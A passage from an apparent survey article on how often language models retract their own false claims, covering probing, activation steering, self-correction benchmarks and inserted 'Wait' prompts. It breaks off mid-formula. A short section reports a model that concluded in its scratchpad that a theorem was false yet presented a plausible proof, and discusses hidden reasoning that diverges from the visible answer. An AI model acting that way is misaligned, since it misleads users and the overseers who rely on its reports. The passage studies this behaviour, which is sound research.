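But the high precision depends partly on the mix of true and false answers in the test. A small rate of mistaken retractions lowers precision more when most of the claims are true. Suppose the same model wrote biographies containing 1,000 claims, of which 100 were false, and retracted true and false claims at the same rates as in the test. It would withdraw about 26 false claims and about 25 true ones, so its precision would be about 50%.

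The share of its wrong answers that Llama3.1-8B retracted varied with the wording of the question. It was 26% with questions such as "Name an association football player who was born in Naples, Italy", 46% when the question began "Can you name", and 6% when it ended "Just name one". The last wording may make the model less likely to add anything after the name. Model size may also matter. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama3.1 retracted 53% of its wrong answers with 91% precision, but Yang and Jia built a separate test set for it, so the two models were not tested on the same wrong answers.

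Some of the low recall comes from models ending their answers early. In 74% of the birthplace examples, Llama3.1-8B wrote a full stop or ended its turn right after the name. Adding "is" after the name, so that the sentence had to continue, raised its recall to 57%. But Qwen2.5-7B almost never stopped there and still withdrew only 11% of its wrong answers.

### The same error in the user's turn and the model's turn

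*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares two conversations containing the same error. In one, the user asks for 1 + 1, the model's turn already contains "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own turn, a lack of arithmetic ability can't explain the failure.

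Tsui counts a success when the model reaches the right final answer, and defines the self-correction blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in model's turn) / P(right answer | error in user's turn)

A blind spot of 0 means the model does equally well in both positions, and 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own turn. If it never recovers in the user's turn either, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

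The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models actually made. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models without hidden reasoning. Tsui also tested two closed models from Anthropic. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

| Model | Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
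|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 open models | User's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Average of 14 open models | Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | User's turn | 82.2% | 88.4% | 38.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Model's turn | 69.2% | 32.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | User's turn | 99.7% | 97.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Model's turn | 42.7% | 65.5% | 57.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot on school mathematics is 1 − 65.5/97.4, or about 33%. Averaged over the three sets, the blind spot is 41.4% for Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Haiku. Both models are several generations old. Newer closed models are hard to test this way because most providers don't let developers write the beginning of the model's turn.

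Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with reasoning switched off, recovered from 0.4%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when a model does badly in both positions. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 18.1% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 2.0% when it was in its own. The gap is 16 percentage points, but the blind spot is 89%.

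The gap also appears outside mathematics. Tsui found an average blind spot of 62.8% in four open models on logic puzzles and problems that involve tracking objects as they change places.

The comparison changes both whose error it is and whether the model has to write anything more. "The answer is 3" is a complete reply, so a model with that sentence in its own turn can stop there, much as Llama3.1-8B often stopped after a name, but a model that receives it in a user's message has to respond. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of the speaker's role and the position in the conversation.

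A model's response to a user's error is also an imperfect measure of its ability to recognise false claims. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models that correct false claims in users' messages often mix the correction with agreement, and they push back less when the user attributes the claim to a textbook than when the user attributes it to a friend. If deference lowers a model's score on users' errors, the blind spot understates how much of that ability the model leaves unused in its own answers.

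### Errors that models make themselves

Tsui also collected errors that models had made and failed to correct, then put each one in a user's message to the same model. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of these cases. Llama-3.1-8B corrected about 14 of 130 factual errors and 6 of 138 mathematical ones, and Qwen2.5-7B corrected about 4 of 76 factual errors.

By comparison, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65% of the inserted school mathematics errors when they were in the user's message. Some of its own errors came from harder problems. In one collection, its correction rate rose from 9.9% to 12.4% after Tsui removed the two sources of olympiad-level problems. A mistake inserted into an otherwise sound solution may also be easier to find than one that comes from the model's own misunderstanding.

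A blind spot cannot be calculated for these errors because Tsui sampled only errors that the models had left uncorrected, which makes the success rate in the model's turn zero by construction. The 4.3% to 10.8% is a lower bound on the share of these errors that the models had the knowledge to correct. Some of the remaining errors were probably beyond the models' ability, but the models may have been able to recognise others as errors without finding the right answer.

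Injecting an error lets an experimenter show that a model has an ability it doesn't use, but not how often ordinary errors call for that ability. Tsui therefore warns against reading 64.5% as the rate at which deployed models fail to correct themselves. A model's own errors are realistic, but the model may fail to correct one because it lacks the knowledge. Yang and Jia avoid this problem by discarding wrong answers that the model can't refute, so their recall applies only to the answers that remain.

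Training results give some evidence that injected errors differ from a model's own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), training models on a broad set of plausible injected errors wasn't enough to make them correct their own.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tracked models' own errors as they occurred. Four open models without hidden reasoning attempted each mathematics problem eight times, working in numbered steps. For each model, Theron kept only the problems it solved in 15% to 85% of its usable attempts, so the failures weren't simply due to impossible problems. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each attempt.

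Of 2,017 attempts with a wrong step, 231 (11.5%) still ended in the right answer. The share ranged from 7.0% for Qwen2.5-7B to 17.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. These are upper limits on how often the models openly corrected an error and went on to solve the problem, since in some of the 231 attempts they could have recovered silently or by luck.

The models also had to state after each step how confident they were that everything so far was correct. They could have used this to flag errors, but their stated confidence at the first wrong step averaged between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by at least 10 percentage points at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of any other model's. Llama's confidence also dropped that much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps, so even its drops would be an unreliable sign of an error.

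Llama-3.1-8B was in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare their results for a single model.

| Study | False claim | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Jia | Its own wrong name for a profession and birthplace | Withdrawing the name | 25.8% |
| Yang and Jia | Its own wrong name for someone's child | Withdrawing the name | 14.8% |
| Tsui | Injected answer to a trivial question | Right final answer | 13.6% |
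| Tsui | Injected step in school mathematics | Right final answer | 1.9% |
| Tsui | Language-model error in harder mathematics | Right final answer | 2.0% |
| Theron | Its own wrong step in mathematics | Right final answer | 17.1% |

The rates measure different things. Withdrawing a name without finding a better one counts as a success only in Yang and Jia's test, and reaching the right number without withdrawing the wrong step counts as one only in the other two. The problems also differ, and Theron's selection favoured those from which the model had a reasonable chance of recovering. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B left most of its false claims uncorrected on every measure.

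### From single answers to paragraphs

None of these tests measures how often models retract claims while writing a paragraph of facts. The answers are mostly names, sums and solutions to logic puzzles. Yang and Jia suggest testing longer answers next, with requests such as naming 15 politicians born in New York City.

Recall could be lower for long answers because models may recognise fewer of the errors in them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) selected sentences from models' long answers and asked the same models about them in a follow-up question. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated example as more suspect than a randomly chosen accurate one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models did better on short answers.

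A model is unlikely to withdraw a false sentence unprompted if it can't tell the sentence is false even when someone points to it. Suppose a model could refute one in ten of the false claims in its biographies, and it withdrew 26% of those and none of the others. It would withdraw 2.6% of its false claims overall, which is its recall. In a biography of an obscure person such as Ilse Brandvik, it might be able to refute an even smaller share.

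A biography has an advantage over a one-name answer because the model keeps writing after a false claim. After falsely giving Bergen as the birthplace, it could mention a conflicting fact and then detect the conflict. Llama3.1-8B's higher recall after the word "is" suggests that continuing to write could help, but its recall stayed at about 14% on the questions about celebrities' parents.

### Reasoning models

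Models trained to reason before they answer recover from errors far more often than other models. In Tsui's tests, their blind spots were small and sometimes negative, meaning that they did better when the error was in their own turn than when it was in the user's. With the error in its own turn, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% correct answers with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90.8%, compared with 56.7% for the related DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap between the two DeepSeek models.

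But a model can reach the right final answer without retracting an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of models from the R1 and Qwen3 families. On school mathematics problems, the R1 models left the error uncorrected but still reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in under 6%. The paper proposes that the models correct the error internally without writing the correction down. The models also recovered on newly written problems that they couldn't have memorised.

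Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered from 42.7% of the errors in school mathematics and 81.9% of those in harder problems by explicitly backtracking. Two reasoning models could therefore have similar blind spots in Tsui's test even if one retracts its errors and the other works around them. In a biography, a model that worked around an error would contradict its earlier claim without saying so.

The counts also depend on who or what does the counting. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the model judge found open corrections in 26.9% of continuations, while the rule-based count found them in 18.3%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 pieces of reasoning that contained an error but led to the right answer. Eight of the errors were either in a line of thought the model was only exploring or explicitly repaired before the conclusion. In a pilot study, the people rating errors also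 disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. If a model writes "perhaps she was born in Bergen" and then considers Tromsø, it isn't obvious that it made a claim it could retract.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied six open models on trivia questions and on questions about stories and articles. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a hallucinated fact. The models retracted some of these before giving a correct final answer, but the paper doesn't give a retraction rate. It does show that retracting a false claim may not undo its effect on training. When training rewarded a correct final answer, the models became more likely to pick the false facts from their reasoning in later multiple-choice tests. The increase was nearly the same whether or not the models had retracted those facts.

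### Corrections that stay in the hidden reasoning

A false claim that stays in a model's hidden reasoning doesn't need a retraction, but the visible answer can differ from the conclusion the reasoning reached. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes an example from Qwen3-32B. After the user asked "Are you sure?" about a multiple-choice anatomy question, the model's reasoning again arrived at option C, but its visible answer changed to D. A researcher who scored only the reasoning would have missed the change. This isn't a failure of unprompted retraction, because the user had prompted the model to reconsider.

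*Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar mismatch in how reasoning models acknowledge outside influences. It gave models questions with hints and searched their text for keywords that acknowledged the hints. About 87.5% of the hidden reasoning contained an acknowledgement, compared with about 28.6% of the visible answers. A hint isn't a false claim, and keyword searches are crude, so these numbers can't be used as retraction rates. They do suggest that hidden reasoning could contain many more retractions than readers see.

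System cards, which are developers' reports on new models, contain at least one closer example. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, a post on a forum for mathematicians and programmers, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The model was asked to prove a theorem and worked out in its scratchpad that the theorem could not be true. Its final response presented a plausible-looking proof and left out this conclusion, which the reader would have needed. This is a single case that Anthropic reported from reinforcement learning, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

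For more recent models, published results on factual accuracy usually concern whole answers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions it had to answer from memory, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Such totals don't measure how often a model made a false claim and then withdrew it. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its hidden reasoning, which is another reason to measure retractions in the visible answer.

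## Why models fail to notice their own false claims

Llama3.1-8B did not retract 446 wrong names that it had contradicted when asked about them separately. It had the relevant facts, so a lack of knowledge does not explain these failures. The model's activations may not have marked the names as wrong at the time, or they may have done so without the model writing anything about it. The model may also treat text in its own turn differently from the same text in a user's turn.

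The chance that a model retracts a false claim can be split into three factors:

P(retracts) = P(can refute) × P(registers | can refute) × P(says so | registers)

A model can refute a claim if it contradicts the claim when asked about it separately. It registers the error if its activations mark the claim as false just after it writes the claim. The formula leaves out lucky retractions of claims that the model can't refute or hasn't registered as false. Yang and Jia chose only wrong answers that the model could refute, which sets the first factor to 1. Llama's 26% recall must therefore come from the other two factors, how often it registers the error and how often it then retracts the claim. The speaker's turn could affect either factor.

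### What a probe reads just after a claim

To test whether models detect their own errors, Yang and Jia trained linear truth probes on 2,400 answers to questions from three public collections. Half of the answers were correct, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong ones. They trained one probe for each layer of the model, using the activations h at the end of the answer. Each probe computes a weighted sum, w · h + b, and training adjusts the weights w so that correct answers score higher than wrong ones. The training data contained no questions about birthplaces or parents and no labels for retraction.

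Yang and Jia then applied the probes to the models' own answers. The scores were poor at separating correct names from wrong ones, but much better at separating names a model later retracted from those it kept. This pattern appeared from the middle layers onwards and held for all three small models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The models' uncertainty was a much weaker predictor of retraction. Yang and Jia conclude that a model keeps a wrong answer because it internally believes at that moment that the answer is right, even if it would say otherwise in a separate conversation.

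However, the probes were trained on GPT-4-turbo's mistakes, so they may have missed something if a model's own mistakes leave a different trace in its activations. They may also detect something other than belief. A model with a wrong trivia answer in its own turn may already be about to write "is not correct", and a probe could detect that upcoming retraction instead of a judgement about truth. The probe would then predict retraction better than correctness without measuring belief.

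### Steering the reading

Yang and Jia next steered the models towards "true" or "false" at only the last token of the answer, to see whether they would then retract it. They tuned the steering strength by hand on ten extra wrong answers, looking for the lowest strength that worked and still produced natural prose. At double the chosen strength, Olmo2-7B often wrote "Nope" straight after the name.

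Steering towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and steering towards "true" reduced retractions to almost none. For example, when asked for a poet born in Panama City, a steered model answered with Giannina Braschi, then said that she was not the answer and gave her birthplace as San Juan. The method also had some effect in school mathematics, where steering Llama3.1-8B towards "false" at a mistaken step led it to the right final answer in 20% of cases.

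The 70% figure includes correct answers. When the word "is" followed the name, steering raised Llama's recall on the birthplace questions to 97%, with a precision of 50%. These figures imply that Llama also withdrew about 96% of its correct answers. On the parent questions, it withdrew 82% of the wrong answers and about 88% of the correct ones. The direction therefore controls whether a model retracts, but steering every answer along it doesn't help the model tell true claims from false ones. The steering results also don't establish what the probe reads, because a direction that encoded an upcoming retraction would also produce retractions when strengthened.

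### How the reading changes the text

Steering affected retraction partly by changing whether the model stopped after the name. On the birthplace questions, Llama3.1-8B normally stopped there in 74% of its answers. This rose to 99% when Yang and Jia steered it towards "true" and fell to 0.2% when they steered it towards "false". Olmo2-7B normally stopped in 6% of cases, but in almost all of them when steered towards "true". A model that continues may write down the person's birthplace or profession, which puts the conflict with the question in the text.

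But stopping can't be the whole explanation, because steering still changed recall when "is" forced the sentence to continue. Yang and Jia looked for the rest of the effect in attention. In simplified form, an attention head computes

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

where the value vector vᵢ holds the information available from token i, and the weight aᵢ determines how much that token counts. Steering might raise the weight on the name or change the information that later tokens get from it.

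To separate these effects, the researchers copied one component from a steered run into an unsteered one, a method called patching. The table shows the share of wrong answers that Llama3.1-8B retracted when "is" followed the name.

| What the experimenters changed | Steered towards "false": birthplace | Steered towards "false": parent | Steered towards "true": birthplace | Steered towards "true": parent |
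|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.4% | 14.3% | 57.4% | 14.3% |
| Attention weights only | 59.4% | 15.7% | 56.9% | 13.8% |
| Value vectors only | 97.8% | 55.7% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Full steering | 97.2% | 82.3% | 32.1% | 7.3% |

Copying the value vectors of the name's last token reproduced nearly all of the effect on the birthplace questions and much of it on the parent questions. Steering seems to work mainly by changing the information later tokens get from the name, and much less by changing how strongly the model attends to it. The comparison somewhat favours the value vectors, though, because the researchers patched them in every layer but patched the attention weights in only the 48 heads that changed most.

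### Stated confidence at a wrong step

Researchers can use probes to read a model's activations, or they can ask the model to rate its own work as it writes. In Theron's mathematics experiment, models gave one percentage after each step for that step alone and another for everything so far.

The table compares the second rating at the first wrong step with its average in error-free attempts. The AUCs measure how well that rating identifies steps where the solution has already gone wrong, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third column of numbers compares only steps in the same position, such as all the fourth steps. The last column uses only the step's position, not the ratings.

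| Model | Confidence at first wrong step | Average confidence in error-free attempts | AUC of ratings, same position | AUC of position alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 95.5% | 0.537 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 99.3% | 0.561 | 0.708 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.525 | 0.739 |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.500 | 0.706 |

A step's position in the solution predicted whether it was off track better than the models' ratings did. Theron counts every step after a solution goes wrong as off track, so late steps are more often off track than early ones. Phi-4, with 14.7 billion parameters, is about twice the size of the other models and better at mathematics, but its ratings were no more useful. That comparison is based on limited data, since Phi-4 contributed only 66 of the 2,017 errors.

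The two ratings were also inconsistent with each other. If each step rating cᵢ is the chance that step i is right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that the first k steps are all right should be

gₖ = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

If each of five steps has a 97% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is about 86%. At the first wrong step, Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of the individual steps implied roughly 86% confidence that every step so far was correct, but it stated 95%. The models appear to have repeated their rating of the latest step without allowing for the chance of error in the earlier ones.

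Theron also tested whether confidence recovers unusually fast after a drop at an error, which could hide the problem from software that monitors the ratings. Among 117 drops, confidence recovered no faster after drops at errors than after drops in error-free attempts.

These results concern what the models wrote, including the percentages, and a model may have learned to write high numbers whatever its activations contain. Theron leaves three explanations open: having written a step may bias the model towards accepting it, the model may be unable to judge the step, or an internal sign of the error may not affect the percentage it writes.

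### Uncertainty after the first false claim

The probabilities of the next token offer another possible warning. Their entropy measures how widely they are spread:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x)

In Chakrabarti's Qwen3 answers, uncertainty, measured as entropy, subsided within about a token of the first false claim. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability each to Bergen and Tromsø as Brandvik's birthplace. The entropy is then 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the model samples Bergen and the next token is almost certainly a comma, the entropy falls close to zero.

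This rapid fall makes sense because next-token entropy measures uncertainty about what to write next, and a fluent false sentence can be as predictable as a true one. High entropy before "Bergen" could prompt the model to hedge or abstain, but most of that signal is gone by the time the model could write a retraction.

Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, which is uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. Software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. "She came from Bergen" and "She was a native of Bergen" would fall into one group, and "She came from Tromsø" into another. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that immediately followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were also far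 more later claims (10,900) than first claims (2,858).

Chakrabarti concludes that detectors based on a model's own probabilities miss most false claims. But Chakrabarti compares false claims only with each other, while a detector has to separate them from true ones. Later claims have more text before them, which could make the sampled answers agree more often whether the claim is true or false. If semantic entropy fell as much for true claims as for false ones, a detector that adjusted for a claim's position might work just as well. A model writing a single answer also has no alternative answers to compare.

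Chakrabarti's measure of risk provides a mathematical version of the argument. It is defined using the oracle's probabilities, so the model can't calculate it from its own probabilities. This doesn't rule out a related signal in the model's activations.

### Errors that a model registers but does not mention

Yang and Jia conclude that models don't detect most of these wrong answers, because the probes classify the answers as true. Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They used a separate probe to classify each answer as correct or wrong, and steered Llama3.1-8B to retract only the answers classified as wrong. The share of wrong answers it retracted rose from 26% to 74%, and 81% of the answers it retracted were in fact wrong. On a test set split evenly between correct and wrong answers, these figures imply that it also retracted about 17% of the correct answers, compared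 with nearly all of them when every answer was steered.

This suggests that the activations contain information about correctness that the belief direction does not capture. Whether the model had registered the error then depends partly on what "registered" means, because a classifier could find the information but the model made little use of it in its later text.

When the R1 reasoning models in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* recovered from a planted error without openly correcting it, something in the model must have counteracted the error in at least some cases. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the birthplace experiment may not do the same, since they usually kept the wrong name.

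Internal signs of an error can also appear before a model writes a correction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards subjects unrelated to the question it was answering. Sometimes the model broke off, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to the question. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, the researchers found 26 features associated with self-correction. In 146 episodes where the model corrected itself, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in episodes without a correction. Their activity began to change before the correction and fell to 2.1 times the baseline afterwards. Features related to backtracking, such as those for apologies and mentions of mistakes, became more active as the correction approached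 and peaked shortly after it.

In those episodes, a sign that something was wrong appeared before the model wrote its correction. But the errors were digressions, not false claims. A paragraph about body positions is visibly out of place in an answer about probability, whereas "Bergen" fits in a biography of a Norwegian even when it is false. The researchers also selected episodes in which the model corrected itself, so the timing can't show how often similar features become active without a correction.

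### Signals before an answer and after it

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) distinguishes two estimates a model might make. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated without reference to any particular answer. P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. A model needs something like P(IK) to decide whether to abstain and something like P(True) to decide whether to retract.

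P(IK) and P(True) can disagree. Suppose a model knows of many politicians born in New York City, so its P(IK) for that question is high. If it then wrongly names Hillary Clinton, P(True) should be low. The high P(IK) may still have been right, because the model could have given a good answer. A model can also refute a specific claim even when it would have struggled to produce the right answer. For example, GPT-4 failed to recognise that 9677 is prime but could reject 13 as a factor.

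Ilse Brandvik is a harder case. A model with no information about her should have a low P(IK) for her birthplace, which would give it a reason to abstain. Once it has written "Bergen", it has nothing to check the city against. P(True) might also be low, but only because Bergen is one guess among many. That could justify flagging the claim, but the model would have no specific evidence for retracting it.

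Signals that appear before a model answers can depend entirely on the question. Chakrabarti cites *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025), on features that govern whether a model refuses to answer or hallucinates. Such a feature could respond to Brandvik's name before the model has written anything. It would indicate that the model lacks information about her, whether the biography then said Bergen or Tromsø.

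Signals about a particular answer can only appear once the answer has begun. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in the tokens that contain the exact answer. In a long biography, a probe that reads only the final full stop could miss an error that was detectable at the word "Bergen". Yang and Jia sensibly read their belief probe at the end of the name, but it still separated true from false poorly.

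How a model is asked also matters. The question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" doesn't contain the claim about New York, so the model only has to recall a birthplace. When the model has just named her as a New Yorker, the false claim is already in the text, and nothing prompts the model to recall her birthplace. Theron proposes a more closely matched comparison for mathematics, in which a model would judge its own partial solution in a new conversation with the confidence ratings removed. If it then found the errors that its ratings had missed, the failure would come from judging while writing, not from a general inability to judge.

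### The same error in the user's turn

Tsui looked for the source of the self-correction blind spot in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each injected error, Tsui recorded the activations at its last token in both positions and averaged the difference:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ in the model's turn − hᵢ in the user's turn)

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. The error's text is the same in both positions, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what is specific to the problem. From the middle layers onwards, the directions calculated from different question sets resembled each other more than chance would predict, as expected if d represents whose turn it is rather than a particular kind of mathematics.

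Tsui then subtracted a multiple of d at the last token of an error in the model's own turn, which moved the activations towards their state in a user's turn. Tsui derived d from the school mathematics problems but applied it to all three question sets. Stronger steering, up to three times d, generally produced more correct final answers. A random direction of the same length had little effect, and steering the opposite way generally didn't help. The exception was Qwen on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was only 18%, leaving little room for improvement.

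Steering raised Llama's share of right answers on the trivial questions from 13.6% to 48.6%. Based on the published blind spot, Llama would get about 80% right when the error was in the user's turn, so steering closed roughly half of the gap. With steering at five times d, Llama's score fell to 27.3%. It also occasionally wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting the error, as though its own text were a message from the user.

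That odd behaviour supports the idea that d represents conversational role, and suggests that the model corrected the error partly by treating it as something to reply to. Models have seen many examples of assistants correcting users, and Tsui attributes the blind spot to a shortage of training examples of assistants correcting themselves. When the same error was in a user's message, models wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" 179.5% more often on school mathematics and 73.6% more often on the harder problems than when it was in their own answer.

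The experiment doesn't show which factor in the formula depends on whose turn contains the claim. The model might detect the error in both turns but respond to it only in the user's, or it might detect it only in the user's turn. Applying a truth probe to the same false claim in both turns would help distinguish these explanations. Correction also depends on more than role. Adding "Wait" after an error helped both models considerably while barely moving their activations along d.

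### Unused ability and failed detection

Tsui concludes that models can correct errors but don't do so in their own turns, while Theron concludes that models fail to detect their errors in the first place. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. The studies used different errors and measured different things.

Tsui used injected errors for the main comparison. Models could often correct the same errors when they appeared in a user's message, so P(can refute) in the formula was fairly high. In Theron's experiment, the models made the errors themselves, and the misunderstanding that causes such an error can also keep the model from noticing it.

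Tsui's smaller test on models' own uncorrected errors narrows the difference between the two results. When those errors were moved to a user's message, the models reached the right answer in at most about one case in nine.

The models in Theron's study also had some unused ability, because they repaired some of their errors when the experimenter inserted a low confidence rating. But they may not have been able to produce that warning themselves. Theron measured only whether a warning appeared in the ratings, so the errors might still have left a trace in the activations.

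Both conclusions can apply to a single error, as with the wrong names Yang and Jia collected. The model could refute a name it had written when asked a separate question, so it had an ability it didn't use. But the probe tended to classify the name as true just after the model wrote it, so the model also seems to have failed to detect the error at the time.

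## Prompting a correction while the answer is being written

A model may leave a false claim in its answer even if it could refute that claim in a separate conversation, because nothing in the answer makes it check. The software that runs the model can prompt a check without retraining by inserting words into the unfinished answer, changing the model's activations, or passing the answer to another model. Researchers have tested at least five versions of this approach, mostly on names and mathematics.

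| Intervention | What triggers it | What it adds or changes | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | An error the experimenter put there | The word "Wait" after the error | The model reworks the problem |
| "is" | The end of a name | The word "is" after the name | The model finishes the sentence, sometimes contradicting the name |
| Low confidence rating | A wrong step the experimenter has located | A rating of 10% in place of the model's own | The model sometimes goes back over its work |
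| Gated steering | A probe that classifies the answer as wrong | Activations shifted towards "false" | The model withdraws the answer |
| Second model | The second model's judgement of the opening words | A sentence that begins with "Correction:" | The second model writes the rest |

### Inserting "Wait" or "is"

Several reasoning models most often begin with a word that signals a correction when they continue from an error in their own turn. Tsui gave other models the same start by placing "Wait" directly after the injected error. The blind spot fell by 89.3% on average, and the share of correct final answers rose by 156% in relative terms. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

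The table shows how often the final answer was correct when the error was in the model's own turn, averaged over Tsui's three question sets. The last column gives results for a reasoning model from the same family or the same model with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
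| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

A single word can't teach a model arithmetic, so these models must already have been able to fix most of the errors. But because every item in the benchmark contains an error, reconsidering could only help. The 89.3% therefore doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

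Yang and Jia measured both effects for the word "is". Llama3.1-8B's recall on the birthplace questions rose from 26% to 57%, while its precision fell from 90% to 83%. On a test set with 601 wrong and 601 correct answers, those figures imply that the number of correct answers withdrawn rose from 17 to about 73. Recall didn't improve on the parent questions. On the birthplace questions, it fell from 11% to 10% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 13% to 7% in Olmo2-7B. Those two models seldom stopped after the name, so adding a word to keep them writing could help little. Sentences in a biography usually continue past the name anyway, so the benefit there would probably be small.

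Text placed before the question can matter nearly as much. Yang and Jia opened one version of the prompt with the false statement that Barack Obama was born in New York City, to try to bias the model. Llama's recall rose to 47%, with 81% precision. The sentence about a birthplace may have made the model more likely to mention one after the name, but they didn't test this.

### A low confidence rating after a wrong step

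Theron cut off solutions to mathematics problems right after the first wrong step, where the models normally rated their own confidence. He replaced their ratings with 95% or 10%, then sampled eight continuations of each solution. He used 80 solutions for each model except Phi-4, which had 25. Both ratings have the same format, so a difference between their continuations comes from the number and not from the interruption. In another version, Theron kept the original ratings and added a sentence such as "Wait, I think Step 4 contains an error."

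The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever the model rated the whole solution below 50%.

| Model | Own rating | 95% inserted | 10% inserted | "Wait" sentence | 10% inserted, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
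| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 38.5% |

Without the instruction, the low rating led to between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points more right answers than the high one. The smallest gain was Mistral's, partly because the 95% rating made it do worse than usual. The low rating gave Mistral only 1.8 points more than it got with its own ratings.

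The low rating does not indicate what went wrong, yet with the instruction it worked almost as well as the explicit sentence in three of the four models. Most continuations still failed. With both the low rating and the instruction, Llama used backtracking language in 92% of its continuations but reached the right answer in only 33%. Theron's figures may understate how often an inserted doubt would lead to a useful retraction of a fact, because a mathematics problem requires a correct answer, while withdrawing Bergen improves a biography even if the model cannot supply Tromsø.

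### Steering only the answers that look wrong

Yang and Jia's gated steering uses a probe trained on the model's own correct and incorrect answers. The method steers the model towards "false" if the probe classifies an answer as wrong, and towards "true" if not. It raised Llama3.1-8B's recall from 26% to 74%, at 81% precision.

The probe's accuracy accounts for nearly all of this result. It classified 82% of answers correctly, and steering without a probe made Llama withdraw 93% of wrong answers. If the probe is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the expected recall is 0.82 × 0.93, or 76%. A better probe could therefore raise recall much more than stronger steering could. When the probe classifies a wrong answer as correct, steering towards "true" can also suppress a retraction that the model would otherwise have made, an effect the averages don't show.

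The 82% comes from questions of the same kind as the training questions. Yang and Jia note that probes that detect hallucinations well on familiar data often fail to generalise. A biography also has no single answer position. Any name, date or place could be wrong, so the software has to select which of them to check as well as what to do.

### Detectors that run during a long answer

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes probes built for this purpose. They look for entities, such as people, places, dates and citations, that the model has made up. For each token i the probe computes

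pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

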